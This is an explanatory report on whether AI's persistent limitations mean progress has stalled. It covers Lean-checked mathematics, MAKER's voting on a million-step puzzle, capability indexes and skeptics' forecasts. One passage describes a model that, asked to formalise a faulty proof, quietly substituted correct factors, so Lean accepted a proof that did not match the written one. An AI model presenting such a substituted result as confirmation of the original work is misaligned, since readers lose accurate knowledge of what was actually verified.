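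Mathematics has a checker, Lean, that comes close to this ideal. It is a programming language in which an author writes the definitions, theorem and proof in enough detail for a computer to verify every step. A finished proof must not add assumptions of its own or contain the keyword "sorry", which marks steps the author hasn't proved yet.

Without a formal proof, specialists have to do the checking. In February 2026 OpenAI attempted ten research problems from a challenge called First Proof. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) acknowledges that correctness on these problems is "hard to establish without expert review". Scientific American reported that experts quickly began to question several submitted solutions that had looked credible, and that proper vetting would take days.

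### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from an unreleased model. They form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation of about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. If each family answers one problem, the model produced something worth publishing for about 9% of the problems. With so many failures, the collection's value depends heavily on how well someone separated the good proofs from the bad.

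Only about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to repository data reported in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI warned that some of the others might contain errors. A day after the release, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in one that also undermined the other two, and it revised 14 more (Mint, *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*). Writing an argument in Lean should expose such a sign error. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

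Alex Townsend of Cornell thought OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first. The company had done something close to this in August, when it released ten results with a Lean proof of each. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* estimates that finding the solutions would have cost about $2,000 at OpenAI's public prices. Scientific American reported that, according to experts, two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Lean couldn't have caught this because it only checks whether a proof is valid.

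A Lean proof also doesn't guarantee that the version written for people is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a simple example. The theorem is that

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1.

GPT-6 Astra was given a faulty proof that factorises an expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this product equals −1, while the original expression equals 1. When asked to write the proof in Lean, Astra instead used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted this version, although the proof it was supposed to confirm was wrong.

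Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. For example, the paper claims a bound that uses four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean result uses five and is therefore weaker. The researchers don't claim that the paper's proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Readers who only want to know whether the theorem is true can rely on Lean after checking that the formal statement means what it should, but anyone who wants to learn from the written argument still has to check it.

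### A million steps without an error

Most long tasks have no equivalent of Lean, but a system can check each step by asking a model several times. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tried this on a Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Their system, MAKER, handles each move as follows:

1. Give a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, the strategy, the previous move and the current position. Ask only for the next move and the position it leads to.
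2. Discard the answer if it runs past 750 tokens or has the wrong format.
3. Otherwise count it as a vote, and keep asking until one answer is k votes ahead of every other.
4. Use the winning position as the starting point for the next move.

Each call sees only one position, so a long record of earlier mistakes can't mislead the model. The voting then reduces the error rate that enters LeCun's compounding formula. If each answer is right with probability p, and all wrong answers agree with each other, which is the worst case, the right answer wins the vote with probability

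1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

For a perfect run, it has to win every vote, so the chance is this number raised to the power of 1,048,575. With p = 0.99:

| Lead required (k) | Chance that a vote picks the wrong move | Chance of a perfect run | Average calls per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically zero | 1 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | practically zero | 2.04 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% | 3.06 |
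| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.08 |

Raising the lead from three to four takes about a third more calls and makes success nearly certain instead of unlikely. GPT-4.1 mini made only about one error per thousand short answers, so a lead of three was enough, and MAKER completed the puzzle without a wrong move.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that every move is equally hard, but neither was quite true. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time. Before Meyerson and colleagues discarded long and badly formatted answers, the first two votes were both wrong on far more moves than expected by chance. Move 10,241 needed 18 votes. In the published examples of wrong answers for that move, the model misread which disc was on top of a peg and then chose the same illegal move.

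Voting lowers accuracy on a step if the model is wrong more often than right. If the model has a 40% chance of giving the right answer and there is only one wrong alternative, requiring a lead of four votes reduces the chance of a correct decision to about 16%. One such step could ruin a run of a million steps. Asking different models helps only partly, because models from different companies often make the same errors. Meyerson and colleagues also suggest varying the wording of the prompt.

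People also did much of the work by supplying the strategy and dividing the task into single moves. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short conventional program would have solved the puzzle, but they wanted to test whether a model could carry out a long plan reliably. In a preliminary experiment, agents divided up the work themselves on multiplication problems that a pocket calculator solves exactly. The system reached a perfect score on five-digit numbers and 95% on six-digit numbers.

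Many jobs are harder to divide this way. MAKER can count votes because correct answers to the same step are identical, but two good paragraphs of a legal brief are rarely identical. Another model could judge whether they mean the same thing, though its mistakes would then affect the vote. Voting also can't supply a fact that the model never learned.

### Computing power, delay and human review

With a lead of three votes, MAKER needs at least three calls per move, or more than three million in total. Larger steps would require far more calls. If one call had to produce 1,000 moves at 99% accuracy per move, only about one call in 23,000 would get them all right. But each small step depends on the one before, so if a call took five seconds, a million steps would take about two months, even with all the votes on a step running at once.

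*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that about ten thousand agents took 88 hours to produce the Navier–Stokes proof, and that translating it into Lean and checking it took another 17. The proof applies to a fluid driven by an outside force, which is not the version most people mean by the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI hasn't published the cost. One outside estimate is near $1 million, while Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that two rival mathematicians allege OpenAI spent about $15 million. The October results needed much less computation, equivalent on average to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking each.

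The time needed for human review doesn't fall at the same rate. If each of the 372 families has one main result, about 216 lacked a Lean proof. At one week per result, checking them would take a specialist more than four years. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant, of which only one had a Lean proof (Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026)). Poor writing adds to the work. Information Age describes a senior mathematician who found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. OpenAI is withholding a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, until a committee of five physicists is convinced it is correct.

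In ordinary office work, checking can use up all the time a model saves. Suppose a lawyer needs an hour to write a memo with ten citations, and a model drafts it in a minute. If confirming that a source supports its claim takes six minutes per citation, the lawyer saves no time. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* warns that busy workers will then skip the checks, and that people may stop checking altogether as errors become rarer. Even reviewers who keep checking can easily miss an invented case if they rarely find errors.

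### Overcome or contained?

MAKER made a million correct moves in a row, so one could say that it overcame the problem of long tasks, at least for this puzzle. Someone who needs the moves has no reason to care which component prevented the errors. But GPT-4.1 mini still made about one error per thousand answers, and without the voting the run would probably have failed within a few thousand moves. One could equally say that the weakness remained and MAKER compensated for it.

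Both descriptions are true, and which is more useful depends on how widely the remedy applies. Lean can check a proof in any area of mathematics that people can express in it, and OpenAI's models can write the formal proofs themselves. The whole system can fairly be said to have overcome the model's unreliability as far as the validity of those proofs is concerned. MAKER is closer to containing the unreliability, because people had to design its steps around one puzzle, and a new task would need a new design.

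A reliable database and a mandatory lookup could stop nearly all citations to cases that don't exist. Checking whether a real case supports the claim requires reading and judgement, and retrieval has reduced errors of this kind but not eliminated them.

Retrieval, tools and checking help much less with other weaknesses. A search engine doesn't help an image classifier recognise a picture that an attacker has altered, and voting fails if the alteration misleads the model every time. Retrieval reduces the number of facts a model has to memorise, but learning to read the documents still takes far more words than a child hears.

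Some skeptics count these additions in their favour, as Marcus did with Astra's symbolic models of the ARC games. The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* describes an earlier essay in which he argued that current models increasingly use symbolic tools, such as code interpreters, to get around the limits of pure language models. The need for such tools supports his diagnosis that networks are unreliable at exact procedures. But the same article reports that an OpenAI model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad without code, search or any other tool. So networks have also improved on their own at work that seemed to need symbolic help.

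## Did progress stall, and does the survival of the limits count for those who said it would?

The Olympiad result came from a model working without tools, so better software around the models can't explain all of the progress since 2018. Several skeptics had expected progress to slow. Their forecasts were more hedged than their titles suggest, and most had no date or measure, so they are hard to score fairly.

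### Four forecasts

About two years before he introduced ARC, Chollet wrote that for most problems deep learning had transformed, such as vision and speech, "we've entered diminishing returns territory in 2016-2017". Marcus quoted this at the start of his 2018 paper. The remark describes the field at the time more than it predicts, and it covers only areas where deep learning had already succeeded. Chollet would be right if image and speech recognition improved more slowly after 2017 for the same effort, regardless of progress in language models.

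In the paper, Marcus wrote that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall", as he had anticipated in 2012. He did not say when it would happen or what measurement would reveal the wall. Since he was discussing human-like flexibility, a reasonable test is whether progress towards general ability slowed sharply within a few years while deep learning remained the main method. He also warned of another "AI winter", a collapse in interest and funding like the one in the 1970s. He wrote that the field "could be in for a sharp downturn" if driverless cars proved unsafe or fell short of full autonomy.

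Piekniewski (2018), in *AI winter is well on its way*, predicted an AI winter without attaching a condition. He was "fairly positive" that it was coming, "perhaps sooner rather than later", though he thought that, as with a stock market crash, it was "impossible to tell precisely when". A large fall in funding and interest within a few years would have confirmed his prediction. He pointed to early signs, some more convincing than others. Andrew Ng, a prominent deep learning researcher, had gone from 0.8 tweets a day in 2016 to fewer than 0.3 in 2018. Nvidia's self-driving car could not go ten miles without a person taking over, and an Uber test car had killed a pedestrian. His technical argument was that image classifiers had stopped improving much at about 100 times the computing power of the 2012 network.

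Marcus's 2022 essay for Nautilus was titled *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, but in it he wrote only that the field "may already be running into scaling limits" and was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns". This forecast is the easiest of the four to test, because he named toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense as the measures on which larger models had begun to falter. He would have been right if bigger models had continued to improve little on these measures.

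"Diminishing returns" also has a weaker meaning, that each extra dollar spent on training improves a model less than the one before, and this was true from the start. In the scaling laws that OpenAI published in 2020, a model's loss falls as a power of the compute used in training. If the exponent is 0.05, for example, ten times the compute cuts the loss by 11%, and another 11% cut takes ten times as much again. Progress can still stay fast as long as budgets grow quickly and small cuts in loss bring useful new abilities. A forecast of a stall makes the stronger claim that progress itself will slow.

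### The record

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives index scores back to December 2021, along with 50% time horizons from METR's older task suite. The table adds a 2026 score from a later edition of the index. Brackets show uncertainty ranges.

| Date | Model | Epoch index | 50% time horizon |
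|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | GPT-2 | – | about 2 seconds |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | – | 9 seconds |
| January 2022 | Megatron-Turing NLG | 110 (94–127) | – |
| March 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 119 (104–122) | 36 seconds (later version) |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126 (115–133) | 5 minutes |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142 (140–144) | 39 minutes |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 150 (147–153) | 4 hours 49 minutes |
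| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162 (159–166) | – |

Megatron-Turing NLG, from Microsoft and Nvidia, was the highest-scoring model in Epoch's data when Marcus's essay appeared. GPT-4 scored 16 points higher a year later, although the uncertainty ranges for models that old are wide enough to overlap. The time horizon grew more than fiftyfold between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5.

Progress also sped up. Epoch fitted two connected straight lines to the best scores and found the closest fit with a break in April 2024. Scores rose about 8 points a year before the break and 15 after. The 90% interval for the speed-up is wide, from 1.3 to 3.1 times, but even the lower end is an acceleration. METR's time horizons show a similar change in October 2024.

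*General capability* compares the index to IQ. A step from 115 to 130 isn't the same gain as a step from 85 to 100, because modelling assumptions determine the spacing. The index can show that new models kept beating old ones across many tests, but the figure "almost twice as fast" depends partly on how Epoch built the scale. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found acceleration on three of four measures and noted that these three draw heavily on mathematics and programming. Developers have worked hardest on those subjects, and a program can check the answers. The fourth measure, based on the WeirdML benchmark, rose at a steady rate. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent training has not emphasised. It also has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would be hard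 to detect.

Funding didn't collapse either. By February 2025, investors had put about half a trillion dollars into the idea that scaling would lead to general intelligence, Marcus estimated in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025). A few months earlier, in *CONFIRMED*, he had predicted that price wars would "keep revenue low" and that profits would be elusive. OpenAI's annualised revenue then rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025, Sherwood News reported in *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). Axios, relying on unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion in September 2026, in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*. Revenue has not stayed low, at least at OpenAI, but these figures don't show whether the companies will earn back what they spent.

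### How the forecasts did

Chollet was probably right about image classification, judging by the plateau Piekniewski described. Part of that plateau was unavoidable, because a classifier that already gets nearly every test picture right has little room to improve.

Marcus's wall did not appear in the years after 2018. He set no date, so he can still say that it lies ahead, but readers then learn very little from the forecast about when to expect it. He had also warned that AI funding could suffer if driverless cars disappointed. In 2022 he described a Tesla that failed to recognise a person holding a stop sign, and he considered safe autonomous driving far from certain. By his own account, the cars had disappointed for years, yet money kept flowing into AI, so the field's funding depended on them much less than he had feared.

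The AI winter that Piekniewski called "well on its way" in May 2018 has not arrived more than eight years later. His forecast set no date, but so long a delay fits it poorly. A funding crash in 2027 would hardly vindicate his reading of the signs, because the boom in between was far larger than the one he thought was ending.

The 2022 forecast failed on two of its four measures, because later models became much better at reasoning and at the commonsense questions that Marcus and Davis had used against GPT-3. The result for truthfulness is mixed. Models improved most on well-documented facts but still invent details about obscure ones. Judging the forecast on toxicity would require separate measurements.

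### Did Marcus mean only pure scaling?

Marcus defended the essay in early 2025 in *Five ways in which the last 3 months*. He wrote that its key claim was that pure scaling, meaning more data and computing power for existing language models, would not lead to artificial general intelligence. Companies had since turned to reasoning models, and he thought the need for this new technique confirmed that scaling alone had reached its limits. He also counted DeepSeek's R1 as partly symbolic because its training uses fixed rules to check some answers.

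His one concession was that the essay "didn't anticipate how well a system like Deep Research might work". He added that Deep Research, OpenAI's agent that searches the web and writes reports, still made the kinds of mistakes he had warned about, including invented numbers and errors in reasoning about time.

Much of this defence fits what Marcus wrote in 2022. He was attacking the belief that more data and larger networks could keep making AI better, and he called the scaling laws "mere observations that might not hold forever". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said nearly the same in late 2024. Epoch AI's later analysis also gives Marcus some support. The best reasoning models gained 14 points a year from September 2024, while the best models without reasoning training had gained only 6 a year since GPT-4.

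Six points a year is slower, but it is still progress. Models without reasoning training rose from 126 with GPT-4 to 138 with GPT-4.5 in February 2025. GPT-4 came out a year after Marcus wrote that diminishing returns might already be near, so the older approach kept producing better models for about three years after that claim. Epoch's comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scaling, because developers also changed their data and training methods over this period. The slower series ends with GPT-4.5 because Epoch classifies every later model as a reasoning model.

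The title of Marcus's 2022 essay refers to deep learning as a whole, and the words "pure scaling" don't appear in the essay. As a remedy, Marcus wrote that the field would very likely need to return to manipulating symbols, by which he meant processing them with something like algebra, logic or computer programs. Reasoning models are still neural networks. Rules grade R1's answers during training, but the finished model runs without them. If grading by a program makes a system symbolic, then DeepMind's Atari player was symbolic too, because its rewards came from the game's own program. Yet Marcus had used that player in 2018 as an example of what deep learning lacked.

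Marcus's defence also makes his forecast harder to test. He now says he was "agnostic" in 2022 about how many more leaps there would be, and that there had been one, GPT-4. GPT-5 scored 24 points above GPT-4, and Claude Fable 5 scored 12 above GPT-5. Marcus could answer that these gains came mostly in mathematics and coding, and Epoch's caveat partly supports that answer. He told Hoffmann in an interview in *Not on the Best Path* that he had coined the phrase "diminishing returns" in the 2022 essay. He presumably meant for language models, since Chollet had already used it about vision and speech, in a remark Marcus quoted in 2018.

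His opponents did not offer a better forecast at the time. LeCun joked that cars with AI-powered driving assistance weren't hitting walls either, and OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for "the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic". Neither man predicted a specific result by a specific date, and LeCun later argued that the errors of language models must compound. Nando de Freitas of DeepMind did make a claim in May 2022: "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" The turn to reasoning training counts against that claim as well, as does the failure of Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. Three months after that date, the best model scored 0.5% on the games of ARC-AGI-3.

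### More code, but not much more software

Benchmark scores can rise quickly while the value people get from the models rises slowly. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They combined records of the developers' work with data on AI tool use to compare those who had adopted a tool with similar developers who had not.

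Demirer and colleagues counted commits, which are saved batches of changes to code. Tools that complete a line as the programmer types raised commits by 40%. The cumulative increase was 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous agents. According to MIT Sloan's summary, the same developers started only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases. Across four app marketplaces, the researchers found a moderate rise in the number of new apps but no rise in total app use.

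They explain the gap by human bottlenecks. Someone still has to decide what to build, review the code and get it ready for users, and more code doesn't speed up that work. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. A standard formula with that elasticity shows how strong the effect can be. If AI input A and human input H matter equally, output is

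Y = (½ A⁻³ + ½ H⁻³)^(−1/3)

With both inputs at 1, output is 1. Raising A to 2.8 (a 180% increase) while holding H at 1 raises output by only 24%. Even an unlimited supply of A would raise output by only 26%. The equal weights are an assumption for illustration, but they give a result close to the measured 30%.

The study supports skeptics who say benchmarks exaggerate the economic effect of progress. It is weaker evidence that the models' persisting limitations cause the shortfall. Unreliable code needs more review, which would add to the bottleneck, but people would still have to choose projects and find users even if the code were perfectly reliable. Commits also vary in size and usefulness, so a 180% increase in commits may not mean 180% more work. Releases still rose by 30%, which is a substantial gain rather than a stall.

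### From a persisting limitation to a stall

The case for a stall runs roughly as follows:

1. Deep learning systems have a serious limitation.
2. Current methods will not remove it.
3. Progress can't continue until someone removes it.
4. Therefore progress will stall.

The limitations described in this report provide good evidence for step 1 and a fair amount for step 2. Step 3 is the weak premise, and skeptics have seldom argued for it separately.

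Piekniewski wrote in his essay that more computing power would achieve little without an "order of magnitude more data samples", which he said were in practice available only in simulated games. He was right that networks need enormous amounts of data, and they still do. But two years later OpenAI trained GPT-3 on hundreds of billions of tokens of text that people had already written. Developers got past the obstacle by supplying more data rather than by building networks that needed less.

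Progress can also continue when a failure becomes rarer without disappearing, as happened with agents' mistakes on long tasks. A search engine or proof checker can catch some of the errors that remain. In other cases, the limitation may not matter much for the task, like KataGo's failure to recognize rings of stones when its opponents don't know how to exploit it.

Step 3 is true for some uses, though. A self-driving car with no person ready to take over can't be allowed to make frequent dangerous mistakes, however well it drives on average. Marcus made this point about radiology in 2022. In 2016 the deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had said that people should stop training radiologists, because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better within five years. Six years later, Marcus wrote, not a single radiologist had been replaced. Where one error can kill someone,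 persistent unreliability is a good reason to expect slow adoption. That doesn't mean progress will stop in programming, where a test can catch the mistake and the model can try again.

### How much evidence is persistence?

Evidence favours one hypothesis over another only if it was more likely under the first. Suppose one hypothesis is that the models' underlying ability stopped improving much after 2022, and the other is that it kept growing quickly. If ability had stalled, the limitations would almost certainly have persisted, say with a probability of 95%. But they would probably have persisted anyway, since models can improve a great deal without becoming perfect. Put that probability at 80%. Learning that they persisted multiplies the odds of a stall by

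0.95 / 0.80 ≈ 1.19

Someone who thought a stall was 50% likely should move to 54%.

Rapidly rising scores are much more informative. If ability had stalled, scores might still have risen rapidly because developers trained models for the tests, but the chance of that is perhaps 10%. If ability had kept growing, the chance of rapidly rising scores would have been about 80%. The rise therefore multiplies the odds of a stall by 0.10/0.80, or one eighth.

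| Probability of a stall | Open-minded reader | Convinced skeptic |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 80% |
| After learning that the limitations persisted | 54% | 83% |
| After learning that scores also rose quickly | 13% | 37% |

The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the second probabilities stay the same once the reader knows that the limits persisted. A skeptic's best reply is to dispute the 10%. If scores had a 40% chance of rising like this during a stall, the open-minded reader would end at 37% instead of 13%. Marcus argued along these lines in 2022, when he wrote that the measures that improved with scale did not capture "genuine comprehension". Evidence from outside the benchmarks, such as the number of software releases, therefore matters more to this dispute than another list of errors.

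Persistence is stronger evidence against people who expected scale to remove the limitations. If they gave hallucination only a 20% chance of surviving until 2026, its survival should make them trust the theory behind that estimate less. This supports the skeptics' diagnoses, but diagnosing a limitation is different from forecasting that progress would stop.

### What the diagnoses could have predicted

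The skeptics' diagnoses were good predictors of where new systems would fail. Marcus expected invented facts and faulty reasoning to persist in more capable products, and they did. In February 2025 he also predicted that reasoning training would work best in mathematics and coding, where developers can produce large amounts of verified data, and less well in open-ended work. Fourteen months later, Epoch found the clearest acceleration in mathematics and programming, which fits his prediction, although those subjects also have the most suitable benchmarks.

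To forecast a delay from a diagnosis, a skeptic needs to know how often the system fails now, how much failure a particular use can tolerate, and how fast the failure rate is falling. If the error rate halves every h years, the wait is

h × log₂(current error rate / tolerable error rate)

Suppose a model makes a serious error in 3% of cases, a hospital can accept 0.1%, and the rate halves every year. The error rate has to fall thirtyfold, which takes about 4.9 years. If a simple check catches nine errors in ten, errors get through in 0.3% of cases, and the wait falls to about 1.6 years. A skeptic who expects a longer delay would have to argue that errors will fall more slowly or that no such check exists, and either claim can be tested.

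Marcus has proposed at least one test that could support a forecast of this kind. Since 2014 he has suggested testing whether an AI system can watch a film and answer questions about it, such as why a character did something or why a line is funny. He told Hoffmann that he would be "genuinely impressed" by a system that could do this for new films outside its training data, and he compared current models with the average person in the cinema. The test already has a task, a human baseline and a safeguard against memorisation, so he would only have to add a passing score, a date and a probability to make it a forecast.
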